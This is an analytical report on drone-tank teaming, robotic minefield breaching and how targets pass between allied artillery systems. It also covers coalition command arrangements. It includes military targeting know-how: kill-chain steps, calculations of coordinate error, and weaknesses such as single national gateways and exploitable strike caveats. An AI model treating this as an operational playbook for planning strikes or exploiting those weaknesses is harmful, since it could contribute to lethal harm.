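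Much of the equipment is less suitable for working with tanks. A robot that keeps pace with walking soldiers may slow tanks down. An ORIGIN working with armour would need the Javelin anti-tank missile it can also carry, because a machine gun can't stop a tank. The operators would be poorly protected in their open trucks near a tank battle. So far, the US Army's armoured brigades have mostly chosen to add drones but not ground robots.

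### The Multi-functional Strike Troop

The Multi-functional Strike Troop is a company-sized unit that works for the whole brigade. The 1st Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Armored Division took its version to the National Training Center in October 2025. The troop combined FPV drones and loitering munitions with electronic warfare equipment, mortars and scouts in Bradley armoured vehicles.

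The division's weapons deal with distant targets, and the brigade's own reconnaissance squadron deals with what its vehicles can see and shoot. The new troop's drones cover the area in between. Some other US units have replaced their older reconnaissance troops with a drone company, but this brigade kept its squadron and added the new troop to it.

The U.S. Army describes an attack on Barasu, a mock town where visiting brigades often get bogged down. The troop occupied important ground first, then looked for command posts and jammers and attacked defending vehicles with drones. A tank battalion followed, took the town and set up its own defences within hours. The squadron's commander said that at other points the troop stayed "right on the shoulder" of a battalion, destroying vehicles just out of the tanks' sight, including some in well-prepared positions. That helped a stalled brigade move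 again.

According to the army, the troop flew 91 missions and achieved 15 confirmed kills in the force-on-force part of the exercise, where hits are simulated. It also carried out the training center's first live-fire strikes with one-way FPV drones.

These figures show that the troop could find and "hit" vehicles against an opponent who was trying to win. Many of the 91 missions were for observation, so the figures don't give a hit rate. The army's account omits how many drones the troop lost, how many targets it attacked without success and how many enemy vehicles the tanks destroyed themselves. Nobody repeated the battle for Barasu without the drones, so it is unclear whether the battalion won quickly because of the troop, as its officers believe, because the battalion was skilled, or because the defenders made mistakes.

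The troop also launched its FPV drones from fixed observation posts. Tanks that advance quickly can leave such a post behind, and its soldiers then have to pack up, drive forward and set up their antenna again. After the exercise, the brigade went to Europe and began working on ways to launch and fly the drones from moving armoured vehicles.

### Clearing a lane at Project Convergence Capstone 5

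Minefields stop tanks, and clearing them under fire is very dangerous. In a breach, which is an attack through an obstacle, some troops fire at the defenders and blind them with smoke, engineers open a lane, and tanks and infantry then drive through it. One combat engineer quoted in the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* put an engineer's life expectancy in a breach at "about 8%", which is best read as a soldier's way of describing the risk.

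Since the 1980s, US engineers have often used a rocket that pulls a rope of explosives across the mines. That clears about 100 metres, but minefields in Ukraine can be more than 900 metres deep, according to Magnuson (2025), in *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal*. In March 2025, at Capstone 5 in California, the army tried a method with four steps:

1. Small drones flew over the minefield and located the mines.
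2. Their positions went into a shared digital map, so that everyone involved could see them.
3. A self-driving vehicle brought up stacks of small one-way drones, each of which flew off to destroy one mine.
4. A robotic bulldozer drove along the lane to make sure that it was clear.

Reporters saw the third step as a 3D reconstruction on augmented-reality headsets. The reconstruction included equipment that doesn't exist yet, but some of the machinery was in the desert. Defence Industry Europe's *Overland AI showcases autonomous ground breaching capability at Project Convergence Capstone 5* describes a load-carrying robot with a drone launcher, pulling a trailer with a mine-clearing drone. US engineers ran it for two weeks, and the company that supplied the software says the engineers could complete breaching missions on their own by the end. Neither account gives the number of mines the drones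 found, missed or destroyed. The bulldozer is there because missed mines are the danger to a tank crew.

Recognition software like that in the AUKUS trials finds the mines. According to Richardson's *Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations* (2026), the US Army's version works day and night with ordinary and infrared cameras. It should avoid wasting a whole line charge on a single mine, but a dense minefield would take a great many drones if each destroys only one mine.

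*Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* (Enoch and Miller, 2025) describes the breach as the second of three episodes in a larger battle. First, American paratroopers landed with British and Australian forces. Then parts of the 1st Armored Division and "multinational partners" carried out the breach, using teams of soldiers and robots. Finally, the armoured division defended the ground it had taken.

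What the partners did in the breach itself is less clear. Magnuson reports that American and British soldiers coordinated an attack with robotic and crewed vehicles, long-range weapons and electronic warfare. The British Army, which sent over 600 troops, writes that its 22nd Engineer Regiment supported offensive and defensive phases, and that its soldiers tried out Mission Master, a ground robot that scouts ahead. But a British infantry battalion, which exchanged battlefield information with the Australians, had a leading role in defending a mock village. None of the three accounts describes a British robot clearing a lane for an American tank, or an American robot clearing one for a British tank.

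British and American troops had done something similar in Europe several years earlier. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that American Abrams tanks and Bradleys fired to suppress the defenders while remote-controlled British Terrier engineering vehicles cleared a simulated minefield and bridged a tank trench.

Robots also led the ground advance in the Capstone 5 scenario, although the army did not yet have such vehicles in service, according to Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025). Later trials have developed the idea further, mostly without tanks. In April 2026, an infantry brigade carried out a robotic breach in Louisiana, and its commander judged it a success, according to Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026). A company commander launched 25 one-way drones, which the soldiers had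 3D-printed, against bunkers, machine-gun nests and barbed wire. Other drones attacked jammers and dropped smoke before two ground robots moved in, according to DefenseScoop.

Engineers are also still developing line charges. Allums's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (2026) reports that in August 2026, the brigade that had kept the Capstone 5 robot tested a new line charge, filled with explosive slurry, alongside its drones and robots.

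### Allied tanks in Poland and South Korea

Winter Falcon 26, held in north-western Poland on 13 January 2026, brought allied tanks and drones to the same place, but the army's account doesn't show them fighting together. *US Army, Polish Land Forces conduct Operation Winter Falcon 2026* (Gremillion, 2026) describes a live-fire exercise in which American and Polish crews fired their Abrams tanks side by side. It was the first time Polish crews had fired their new version, the M1A2 SEPv3, alongside Americans.

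A static display followed, with drones for reconnaissance and attack, devices that cut an enemy drone's radio link, and Polish vehicles and aircraft. A soldier from a different American regiment also launched a drone during the event. Gremillion concludes that the two armies linked tanks with drones, but doesn't mention a drone finding a target for a tank or a crew changing its plan because of a drone. The event was useful gunnery practice for two armies with the same tank, but it is weak evidence of human-machine teaming.

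About 900 troops took part in an American and South Korean live-fire exercise in March 2026, according to the U.S. Army (2026). Reconnaissance drones located the enemy positions, South Korean and American mortars fired at them, and American Apache helicopters attacked. Ground troops from both countries then closed in, supported by South Korean K2 tanks and K21 infantry fighting vehicles, and engineers helped them through minefields.

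In this attack, a binational force used drones, mortars and tanks together. The drones' information went to the mortars, though, and the tanks benefited only because the mortars had fired first. The army doesn't report whether the K2 crews received the drones' sightings themselves. It also doesn't say which country's drones made the sightings, so its account doesn't show whether any passed from one army's network to the other's.

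South Korea went further in its own exercise in October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (2026), uncrewed vehicles and drones checked a minefield, engineers cleared a passage, and an uncrewed lead team went through ahead of the K2 tanks. An FPV drone also took off from a station on a K21, which is roughly what the American brigade in Europe has been trying to do. The exercise was a demonstration against simulated enemy positions.

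### Why somebody else usually flies the drone

An Abrams has a crew of four: a commander, a gunner, a driver and a loader. In Simon's scenario the loader operates the drone, which seems sensible outside combat, but in a fight the loader has to load the gun. According to Task & Purpose, the US Army's new manual for tank platoons will probably also make the loader the "air guard", who watches the sky for enemy drones. The loader can't do that while looking down at a controller. Simon's scenario illustrates the danger, perhaps unintentionally. Soon after the loader packs the drone away, an enemy drone drops a chemical weapon on the platoon.

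At the Armor School, instructors fly the drones. In 2025 the school had seven instructors qualified to do so and wanted 24, enough for one per tank. Students therefore learn to use what a drone shows them, but the training doesn't test whether an ordinary crew could fly a drone and fight the tank at the same time. Simon expects simpler drones to cut the operators' course from four days to one, and would like the commander and gunner to be able to control the drone as well as the loader. They could then take over when the loader is busy, though in an attack they are busy too.

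Leaders are under the most strain. Bonnema, Hatfield and Sturm expect company and platoon leaders to follow a drone's video on one screen and a digital map on another while also watching the real battlefield through their sights or the open hatch. Messages add to the load. Observers of one exercise in Germany report in ARMOR that a company commander received about 18,000 messages in various chat groups, which is more than 850 a day even if spread over three weeks. The observers recommend fewer channels, short standard reports, and software that picks out messages containing important keywords.

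A dedicated drone operator does some of the filtering for the tank crews. The operator can watch empty fields for half an hour, then send the tanks one sentence about the three vehicles that matter. The operator can also keep operating the drone when the tanks come under fire, since that is when their crews most need a view from above but have the least attention to spare for it.

Armies are short of soldiers, and each drone team takes some from another job. The brigade in Germany, for example, turned one infantry squad in every platoon into drone operators. "If you want to operate 10 drones, you need 10 people," Major General Lee Kyung-jin, the South Korean army's policy chief, told reporters before the October exercise, according to The Korea Times. His army wants one person to supervise several machines, but its chief of staff said this would first require a better network.

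At Capstone 5, soldiers of Australia's 1st Armoured Regiment tried what they call "hyper-teaming", in which one controller runs several ground robots and drones at once. An officer of the regiment told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that, as far as he knew, the Australian Army had never done this. He didn't say how many machines one soldier could handle, or for how long.

How many robots one operator can manage depends on how often they need help. The US engineers' breaching robots mostly drive themselves to a GPS position, and an operator, who can sit inside an armoured vehicle, takes over with a controller when the ground gets too narrow or difficult. One person can manage several of these robots on an open plain, but in a minefield with ditches and wire, two may get stuck at once while a company of tanks waits behind them.

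## How does a drone's sighting become another nation's artillery strike?

A tank gunner can check a drone's report by looking through the sight, but a howitzer crew aims by numbers and relies on other people to find the right place, recognise the right vehicle and copy the coordinates correctly. When the gun belongs to another army, the order also has to pass between the two countries' computers, which has been a persistent problem for allied gunners.

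### One fire mission, step by step

Suppose a British brigade in Estonia has a drone over a wood, and the best-placed guns are French. The British half of the mission could run through ASGARD, a network for finding and striking targets that the 4th Light Brigade tried out in Estonia in May 2025, during the exercise Hedgehog. The French half would begin with a message in the ASCA format (short for Artillery Systems Cooperation Activities), which allied artillery computers use to exchange fire missions. The work divides roughly like this:

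| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks a vehicle in the drone's video | An operator sends the drone to the area and watches the picture |
| Locate | Calculates the vehicle's coordinates | The operator compares the point on the map with the picture |
| Identify | Suggests what type of vehicle it is | Someone confirms that it is hostile |
| Decide | Displays it with the other known targets | A commander decides whether it is worth striking |
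| Choose a weapon | Lists weapons in range and estimates damage to the surroundings | Staff choose, and a legal adviser checks the rules of engagement |
| Clear | Displays the last known positions of friendly troops and aircraft | Staff make sure that nobody is in the way, and someone with the authority to do so approves the strike |
| Send | Converts the fire mission and passes it to the French system | A British operator releases it, and French staff accept it |
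| Calculate | Works out the gun's direction, elevation and propellant charge | The battery's fire direction centre checks the result |
| Fire | Helps to point the gun | The crew loads and fires |
| Assess | Sends back video of the impact | The drone operator corrects the aim and reports the damage |

Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality* (2025) describes the programs that did the British part of this work in Estonia. Altra, from the company Helsing, recognised targets in the drones' video and wrote a short report on each in the standard cursor-on-target format. Soldiers could see such reports on a digital map on their phones. Lattice passed them to SitaWare, where the commander followed the battle and decided what to strike. The target went next to PRIISM for legal review, a damage estimate and the choice of weapon. The staff could then call for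 artillery through FC BISA, the British gunners' fire control system, or send one of Helsing's HX-2 strike drones.

Without such a network, headquarters staff do most of this by talking. The senior artillery officer explains what the guns can reach, the legal adviser comments on the risk to civilians, and other staff check for aircraft. ASGARD should save much of that conversation and the retyping that goes with it. Calibre Defence's description leaves unclear how much of the legal review in Estonia PRIISM performed and how much a lawyer did.

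The decision is harder to speed up because it involves comparing targets. In Calibre Defence's example, a British division facing a Russian tank army would leave most of the tanks to its infantry and nearby guns, and save its rockets for a headquarters or the air defences around it.

*British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that French and Estonian forces also used the network at Hedgehog, but doesn't mention a British drone finding a target for an ally's guns. The mission to the French battery is therefore a composite of things that armies have done separately.

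In the last steps, the drone operator takes over the old job of artillery observer. An older U.S. Marine Corps manual calls the observer the eyes of the artillery and the fire direction centre its brain. Observers used to need a hill or a tower to watch the shells land.

### How wrong the coordinates can be

A satellite receiver gives the drone's position. To calculate the target's position, software also needs the direction the camera is pointing and the distance to the target. A laser can measure the distance. On a drone without a laser, the software works out where the camera's line of sight meets the ground.

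The position error caused by a small error in camera direction grows with distance. If the camera is pointing one degree to the left of where its sensors indicate, the calculated position is off by the distance multiplied by the tangent of one degree. At 3 km, that is 3,000 × 0.01746, or about 52 metres. At 1 km it is about 17 metres, so it helps to fly closer if enemy defences allow it.

An error of one degree up or down can be far worse. From 300 metres above flat ground, a drone sees a target 3 km away at less than six degrees below the horizontal. Without a laser measurement, software that uses an angle one degree too shallow puts the target about 640 metres too far away, while an angle one degree too steep puts it about 450 metres too close. Measuring the distance with a laser almost eliminates this error.

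The software then turns the position into a grid reference. In the Military Grid Reference System, letters and numbers identify a square 100 km wide. The digits that follow give the position within that square, half of them for the distance east and half for the distance north. According to *Military Map Reading 201*, a US guide for soldiers and marines, six digits identify a square 100 metres wide, eight digits a square 10 metres wide and ten digits a square 1 metre wide.

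An eight-digit grid reference gives a position to the nearest 10 metres, and a ten-digit one to the nearest metre. Modern War Institute's *Coalition Fires Quick-Reference (AXS/ASCA/CDS)*, an illustrative crib card for passing missions between allies, wrongly gives these figures as 100 metres and 10 metres. Its advice to use eight digits as a rule is still sensible, since extra digits don't make a measurement more accurate. The American guide warns soldiers not to read ten digits off a 1:50,000 map, because one well-defined point in ten on such a map is more than 50 metres from its true position. Likewise, a drone with a one-degree pointing error can report a position to the nearest metre and be 50 metres out.

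Allies also have to use the same datum, the model of the Earth's shape and position on which coordinates depend. British maps use a 1936 datum called OSGB36, while GPS receivers use a global one called WGS84, according to EDINA Digimap's *Ordnance Survey data and GPS measurements*. *Myths about coordinate systems*, from Britain's national mapping agency, Ordnance Survey, shows that the same latitude and longitude mark three different places in three systems, including these two, and warns that systems in common use can disagree by more than 200 metres.

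The British and global systems differ by less than that, at least from east to west. The gap grows from about 70 metres in Cornwall to about 120 metres on England's east coast, according to the encyclopedia article *Ordnance Survey National Grid*. This fits the mapping agency's illustration, in which all three points lie on a section of map about 300 metres wide.

A British crew at home could therefore send an American battery a position that is correct on the British map but about 100 metres off on the American one. The British grid covers only Great Britain, so this would be a problem on Salisbury Plain but not in Estonia. On the Continent, maps based on the older European datum ED50 can cause a similar error. The British grid error is avoidable, since Ordnance Survey's converter is accurate to 20 cm. Soldiers following the crib card state the datum aloud at the start of a radio exchange,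 check two converted points against a paper map and, if possible, hover a tiny drone over the target to confirm its coordinates.

An operator can partly cancel out random pointing errors by taking several sightings from different places, but this does not remove a datum error, which shifts every sighting the same way. The sightings still agree with one another, so they look trustworthy.

With ordinary shells, the drone operator can correct any of these errors by watching where the first round lands. But the first round also warns the enemy, and each correction keeps the guns in place longer, which is dangerous for crews that survive by firing and driving off. A satellite-guided shell steers to a set of coordinates, so it will hit the wrong place if they are wrong. A strike drone like the HX-2 can tolerate some error in the coordinates because it can search for the target with its camera when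 it arrives.

### How ASCA carries the order across a border

Each major army has its own fire control system. The Americans have AFATDS, the Germans ADLER, the French ATLAS and the Poles TOPAZ. Zhao explains in *Integration of Tactical Communications for Fires in Multinational Environments* that these systems store and describe fire missions differently, so one that receives another's message directly will often reject it or be unable to read it.

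Before ASCA, allies passed fire missions by radio, telephone or teletype, and liaison officers translated them. Bradley and Almanza's *A Call to Evolve Our ASCA* traces the protocol to a 1987 project that took shape in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Fifteen nations were using it by March 2026.

Limpert's *Multinational Fires* calls ASCA a message format, which is more precise than the frequent description of it as software. The allies have agreed which fields a message contains and how to fill them in, and each country has programmed its own system to write and read these messages. A British fire mission starts in FC BISA, which writes it in the ASCA format. A computer called a gateway sends it to the French gateway. ATLAS converts it into its own format and passes it on to the French guns. A foreign message never goes straight to a gun, so the French can always stop it.

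The form has to name the sender and the recipient, which ASCA identifies by an address called a NATO alias. Limpert gives the example of "1.1.A.277.4ID", which stands for the first gun of the first platoon of A Battery, in the 2nd Battalion of the 77th Field Artillery, 4th Infantry Division. When Limpert wrote, the US Army had set up such aliases for only 5.93% of its units, compared with 67.53% in the US Navy and Marine Corps. Other units get a default alias made from their six-digit reference number, which means little to a foreign gunner.

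Besides fire missions, the messages can carry units' positions, movements and remaining ammunition, a US fire control sergeant told Stars and Stripes (2026). *Partner nations evaluate digital call-for-fires at Bold Quest* (Jones-Bonbrest, 2015) describes a 2015 live-fire trial in New Mexico where seven nations with seven different systems exchanged digital calls for fire, and American and Norwegian howitzers fired live rounds in response. Afterwards, an American fire direction officer praised how ASCA helps when one country uses a grid and another uses latitude and longitude.

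Even a correctly converted message can confuse the people who read it. Some NATO armies use an instruction called "restricted when ready", which allows the guns to fire only within a set period. The US Army doesn't use it, so an American crew may receive the full order and still need a liaison officer to explain it.

An ASCA message is a copy of what the sender knew when sending it. If the vehicle drives off or a friendly patrol enters the wood, someone has to send another message. With a shared picture, everyone would see the same data, and a target's movement would show on every screen. Bradley and Almanza say that the ASCA protocol governs how systems write and send fire missions but doesn't give them a common model of the underlying data.

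Allies share map symbols through separate links between their command systems. At Warfighter Exercise 25-4, a large US-led headquarters exercise in 2025, the French and German command systems didn't connect to their own countries' fire control systems. A French officer could therefore see a target on the command map that wasn't in ATLAS, the French fire control system. Staff then had to type the target in by hand or route it through the American command system and back through ASCA.

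Soldiers call this retyping "swivel chair" because the person doing it turns from one screen to another. Limpert warns that a typing error could cause a firing accident or a strike on friendly troops.

### What went wrong at Warfighter Exercise 25-4

Some of these problems had occurred three years earlier, in an exercise described in Kunkleman's *Dynamic Front 22*. Two versions of ASCA were in use and could not communicate with each other. The British artillery brigade headquarters used the older version and the British battalions used the newer one, so their soldiers had to retype fire missions sent between them. An Italian liaison team had to retype every mission because its system was not approved to join the network. The organisers also had to rebuild the exercise database because it contained wrong unit numbers and aliases.

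At Warfighter 25-4, the US Army's III Armored Corps had to connect with three allied divisions, as well as an American division and artillery brigade. Bradley, who coordinates the corps' artillery and other fire support, and Almanza, its senior targeting technician, say they prepared thoroughly but still found the connections fragile.

Each nation usually connects its artillery to the shared network through a single gateway. If the gateway fails, all of that nation's artillery drops out of the exchange, however many guns still work. The American gateway runs on AFATDS, which Bradley and Almanza describe as known for being unstable. Allied systems also had to reach the shared network from their own national networks through improvised connections that broke easily. A single gateway is easier to guard than ten, but in a war it would be an obvious target for hackers and missiles.

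Units also have to be in the system before it can recognise them. Each nation lists its units in a document called Annex E. According to Limpert, the list must include each unit's nation, call sign, type and alias, plus the model and number of weapons for firing units. If a nation leaves a battery out, or sends a new one in the middle of the battle, the others have to exchange its data by hand. This weakness would matter more in a real war, where units are constantly destroyed, merged and replaced, than it did in an exercise with a known list of participants.

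ASCA is slow to fix because every member has to approve a new version. This rule protects countries with older equipment, which a sudden change could cut off. But taking part in an update is voluntary, so the members have ended up with several versions despite the slow approval process.

Bradley and Almanza don't say how many missions failed or how long the repairs took. They are also arguing for a replacement that their own corps wants to build. Their complaints are still credible because Kunkleman and Zhao describe similar ones from other exercises.

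Bradley and Almanza mainly propose moving from messages to a shared layer of data. At a technical meeting in December 2025, participants used such a platform to build a common multinational map. Some partners couldn't share everything, and one program had trouble reading grid locations from another, which is worrying because the grid location is the part of a fire mission that most needs to be right. They next wanted to build an ASCA add-on for the platform and demonstrate it in April 2026, so that allies would depend less on the one American gateway. The agreement between the members allows research but doesn't explicitly allow prototypes.

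They also suggest using large language models to translate old ASCA messages into newer formats. This seems a poor use of them, because where both formats are known, ordinary software can convert a grid reference by a fixed rule and produce the same result every time. A language model might be more useful for preparing a newly arrived battery's Annex E entry, which a person could check before anyone fired.

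Other fixes need no new technology. Kunkleman recommends keeping one permanent database for all NATO artillery exercises and running nine message tests over the real network before each exercise. Units can still fall back on liaison officers. According to Zhao, a Lithuanian artillery battalion in the exercise Combined Resolve 25-01 sent officers with Lithuanian radios to American and British batteries, so missions could go ahead even though the computers were not fully connected.

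### Dynamic Front 26

Much of Dynamic Front, the US Army's main artillery exercise in Europe, consists of practising these connections. In U.S. Army's *NATO's largest artillery exercise on the European continent* (2024), a spokesperson illustrated the aim with the example of an American unit finding a target, an Estonian centre directing the mission and a Finnish battery of K9 self-propelled guns firing. The spokesperson was describing a capability, not reporting a particular strike.

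Dynamic Front 26 ran from 26 January to 13 February 2026 and involved 23 nations in nine training areas across five countries. *Multinational Exercise DYNAMIC FRONT 26* (Romanian Ministry of National Defence, 2026) announced a greater emphasis on command and simulation than before. According to *Dynamic Front 26* (Koesters, 2026), this was because the allies had already proved over the years that they could fire live missions together.

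In the first phase, eight nations met in Cincu, Romania, for a command-post exercise with a simulated battle. A Romanian brigade sent fire missions to a Spanish rocket battalion, which passed them to its platoons in Spain, more than 1,500 miles away. This did test whether an order could cross several countries, but not whether a drone could find the target or a rocket could hit it.

Live firing followed in four countries. On 9 February, Romanian and Polish soldiers at Cincu fired a HIMARS rocket launcher, and American paratroopers trained with light howitzers in Germany. The published accounts don't give the number of live or simulated missions, or how many live missions came from another country's sighting. They also don't trace any strike to a drone.

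People have used the exercise's best-known number, 1,500, to mean different things. In *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026), Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the headquarters that ran the exercise, said that the allies must be able to find, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets in 24 hours. Colonel Jeff Pickler, the deputy commander, included striking them and assessing the results. Gosselin-Malo's report for Defense News described 1,500 strikes that crews "were expected to conduct" daily in a major war. All three accounts describe a requirement for a hypothetical war, and none reports that the exercise reached this rate, even in simulation.

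The requirement shows why retyping is such a problem. Spread evenly over a day, 1,500 targets would mean a new one every 58 seconds. If copying each mission from one screen to another took two minutes, the typing would take 50 hours a day.

Pickler doesn't believe that people could process so many targets and wants AI to do most of the processing. His unit's software was still in development, and the plan is to test it in 2027, when Dynamic Front merges with a more experimental exercise. The developers want the program to agree with human analysts on 90 to 95% of targets. At 1,500 targets a day, the program and the analysts would still disagree on 75 to 150. Agreement is also a limited measure of accuracy, since the analysts can be wrong.

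The other notable claim is that the participants set up their network in one-sixth of the time that earlier exercises had needed. This is the time taken to connect headquarters and computers before the exercise's missions could start, not the time taken to strike a target. Carpenter compared it with "some of the previous exercises", but neither he nor his staff gave a time in hours or days, so setup could have fallen from six days to one or from six hours to one.

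The participants had also rehearsed for months. Colonel Jeff Fuller, the operations officer, said they had connected six national networks in advance during an event called Dynamic Quest. Some of the time saved in February had therefore already been spent on preparation the previous autumn and winter. That is still progress, because allies who keep their networks connected all year would be ready sooner in a crisis. But it doesn't show that an army that missed the rehearsals could join in a sixth of the time.

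### Three minutes, compared with what?

Armies want faster fire missions because targets move. A vehicle driving at 5 metres a second (18 km/h) covers 900 metres in three minutes, and another 300 metres if the shell then flies for a minute. Gunners can aim ahead of the vehicle, but if they misjudge its speed by 1 metre a second, they will be 240 metres off after four minutes, and their calculation is useless if the driver turns at a crossroads.

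So three minutes is quick enough for a howitzer that has just stopped to fire, but not for a moving tank, unless the drone keeps sending new positions or the weapon can steer. After two hours, the tank could be 36 km away, so a process that slow only suits targets that stay put, such as bridges, depots and some headquarters.

Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that reaching a decision took three minutes in the African Lion drill. It isn't clear whether that time began when a sensor found the target or when the report reached the operations centre. It may not include loading the guns or the shells' flight to the target.

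His estimate of two or three hours for the old method is even harder to check, because he didn't name an earlier drill with a similar target and staff. He also had an interest in the result. The North Africa Post's *Defense* (2026) identifies him as a project manager in the directorate that brought the new technology to the exercise. The official summary, DVIDS's *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (2026), repeats that the tests shortened the kill chain but gives no times.

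Maven, the Palantir platform that the staff used, plausibly saves some time. Sources told CBS News that the staff could question it in plain English through Anthropic's language model Claude. Staff used to call several people to find out which guns were in range and what else was near the target, and software can answer such questions in seconds. To measure the time saved, the army could give the same targets to two similar staffs, one with Maven and one without, and record how fast each worked and how many targets it handled correctly.

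Senior officers have given at least two accounts of how much time ASGARD saves. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said that the time to "see, decide, and strike" had fallen from hours to minutes, according to the British Army. Another senior officer told journalists that the digital targeting chain might have taken "hours or even days" before and now took "seconds or minutes", as Rozouvan reported. The British Army defines that chain as running from finding a target to attacking it. A strike drone or a shell usually takes more than a few seconds to reach its target, so "seconds" probably refers to the time the software takes.

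Neither officer described the cases behind the old and new times, and the old time depends heavily on the target. Infantry or a tank crew could always shoot at once at something in front of them. A strike takes hours when the target is out of their reach and the report has to go up to a brigade, division or corps, where staff compare it with other reports. If the British Army compared a target of that kind with one that a brigade dealt with by itself in Estonia, part of the time saved came from skipping headquarters and not from the software. Skipping headquarters might well be a good idea, but an army could do it without buying anything.

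Walker also said that ASGARD helps to double the army's lethality, and the British Army expects it to make the force ten times more lethal within ten years. Faster targeting alone can't achieve this. Calibre Defence points out that the project had shortened the time from finding a vehicle to targeting it, but had not settled what the brigade would fire in large numbers. With the same number of shells, a brigade that finds targets faster can be more selective about which ones it shoots at, but it can't destroy more of them for long. The army's existing radio system also has too little capacity for the data, so the brigade used newly bought radios in Estonia.

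## Who commands a mixed force from several nations?

A network can send a fire mission from one army to another in seconds, but the gun doesn't fire until someone with the right authority approves it. In a multinational force, several people from different national forces usually hold that authority, because each government sets conditions when it lends its troops and machines.

### Three meanings of "control"

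Controlling a drone can mean receiving its pictures, steering it, or authorising a strike on what it finds. A nation can share the pictures and keep the rest. NATO sets out the technical options in STANAG 4586, a standard meant to let one country's control station work with another country's drone. It has five levels (the examples are illustrations):

| Level | What an ally can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
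| 1 | Receive the drone's pictures and data indirectly | A British headquarters forwards the video to a French one |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone | A French battery picks up the video with its own antenna |
| 3 | Operate the camera or other payload | A French observer turns the camera while a British pilot flies |
| 4 | Fly the drone, except for launch and recovery | A French operator takes over in the air, and the British team lands it |
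| 5 | Launch and recover the drone | A French team also launches and lands it |

In the standard's third edition, the numbered levels are independent of one another, so an ally can operate the camera without being able to fly the aircraft. The owner can also let an ally monitor something without controlling it. An ally who can only monitor the flight could, for example, see where the drone is and hold fire until it has passed.

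The standard counts weapons as payload, so an ally with Level 3 control of an armed drone might be technically able to release its weapon, but no level gives anyone permission to do so. NATO left such matters to the armies and wrote that complying with the standard "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability. The standard doesn't cover how well operators must be trained or how the armies plan to share their drones.

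From Level 2 upwards, the ally also needs a ground terminal that can communicate with the drone's radio. If the drone doesn't use the standard messages, its manufacturer generally has to supply software that translates them. NATO (2017) has since issued a newer edition. The U.S. Army still builds its drone protocols on the standard, with a more robust process for handing a drone from one operator to another.

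Most of the sharing in the AUKUS trials corresponds to Level 1. At the Army Warfighting Experiment in March 2026, for example, the Americans and Australians could see what the British drones had found but could not move the drones.

### What a government lends and what it keeps

NATO has very few forces of its own, so its commanders mostly use troops that governments lend them. Governments often lend units under operational control, which NATO defines as the authority to give a unit specific missions, usually limited by task, time or place. The allied commander can't split the unit up to use its parts separately, and isn't responsible for its supply or administration under this authority. The nation keeps full command. The American definition of operational control is broader and lets a commander reorganise the forces, so two allied officers can mean different things by the same term.

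If Denmark lends a British brigade a howitzer battery with its own drone team, the brigade commander can order the battery to support an attack until Friday. But the commander needs Denmark's permission to separate the drone team from the guns and send it to a tank battalion. This complicates human-machine teaming, which often pairs a drone from one unit with a gun from another.

Governments also attach restrictions, known as caveats, which may keep troops out of a certain area, rule out a type of mission or require a call to the capital. The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* lists caveats, differing procedures and differing doctrines among the things that slow coalitions down. Caveats can apply to information as well as troops. When Germany sent reconnaissance jets to Afghanistan in 2007, its parliament's mandate restricted the sharing of their pictures with the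 separate American-led counter-terrorism operation.

Countries in a coalition may also be bound by different treaties. Britain has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States has not. The convention allows its members to fight alongside non-members, but they may not expressly request cluster munitions where the choice of ammunition is theirs alone. A British drone operator who calls for fire from an American battery therefore has to be careful about which ammunition to request.

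Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may use force, cause similar trouble. If a drone films two men digging beside a road at night, one army's rules may let its soldiers treat this as a sign of hostile intent, while another's may require clearer evidence that an attack is about to happen. Allies can agree on common rules, but each government can still impose stricter ones on its own troops. Coalition headquarters therefore often include national officers, known as "red card holders", who can stop their own country's forces from taking part in a strike that its rules forbid.

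### One target, three nations

Suppose nation A's drone finds three trucks and an antenna beside a farm. Nation B supplies the commander of an allied headquarters and runs the targeting software there. Nation C has lent the headquarters a howitzer battery within range of the farm. Arrangements vary between coalitions, but the nations would typically divide the work as follows.

**A identifies the target.** Its operator has the live video and reports what the trucks appear to be, how certain the identification is and when they were last in view. A may send only a still picture and a grid reference, because the full video would reveal how good its camera is. The others then have to rely on A's identification.

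**B ranks it.** NATO is developing software called Next Generation Targeting to do this. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, the software should reduce 10,000 potential targets to a list of 1,000. Staff would enter the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds. If they enter only the common NATO rules, the software may put the farm at the top of the list even though C's government forbids its guns to fire there. Entering every nation's restrictions would solve this, but some governments will hesitate to disclose theirs, because an enemy who learned that C never fires within a certain distance of a farmhouse would park beside farmhouses.

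NATO describes human judgment as the ultimate authority in this system, but a commander who receives the 1,000 targets may never look at the other 9,000. The people who set the ranking rules therefore have considerable influence over what the force attacks.

The unit that holds the ground, which may come from a fourth nation, clears the artillery fire by confirming that none of its soldiers are near the farm. Airspace staff check the path of the shells. Nation A's drone can't confirm on its own that the area is clear, because it sees only a small area and may not recognise a friendly patrol under trees.

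**B's commander approves the strike, and C must agree before its battery fires.** The commander can order C's battery to support the force, but C's representative checks the order against C's restrictions and can refuse. The battery's own staff then check the fire mission. If C refuses, the headquarters has to find another weapon or call off the strike.

Now suppose the trucks belonged to an ambulance unit. Each nation answers for what its own people did and normally deals with them through its own military justice system. Investigators would ask whether A's operator had good reason to call the trucks a command post, whether B's commander took reasonable steps to check, and whether C's crew had information that should have made them stop. They would also need to know what the software displayed at the time. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General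 Marcus Annibale of NATO Allied Command Transformation wants the targeting system to offer commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable" options. Without a traceable record, each nation could plausibly blame the others.

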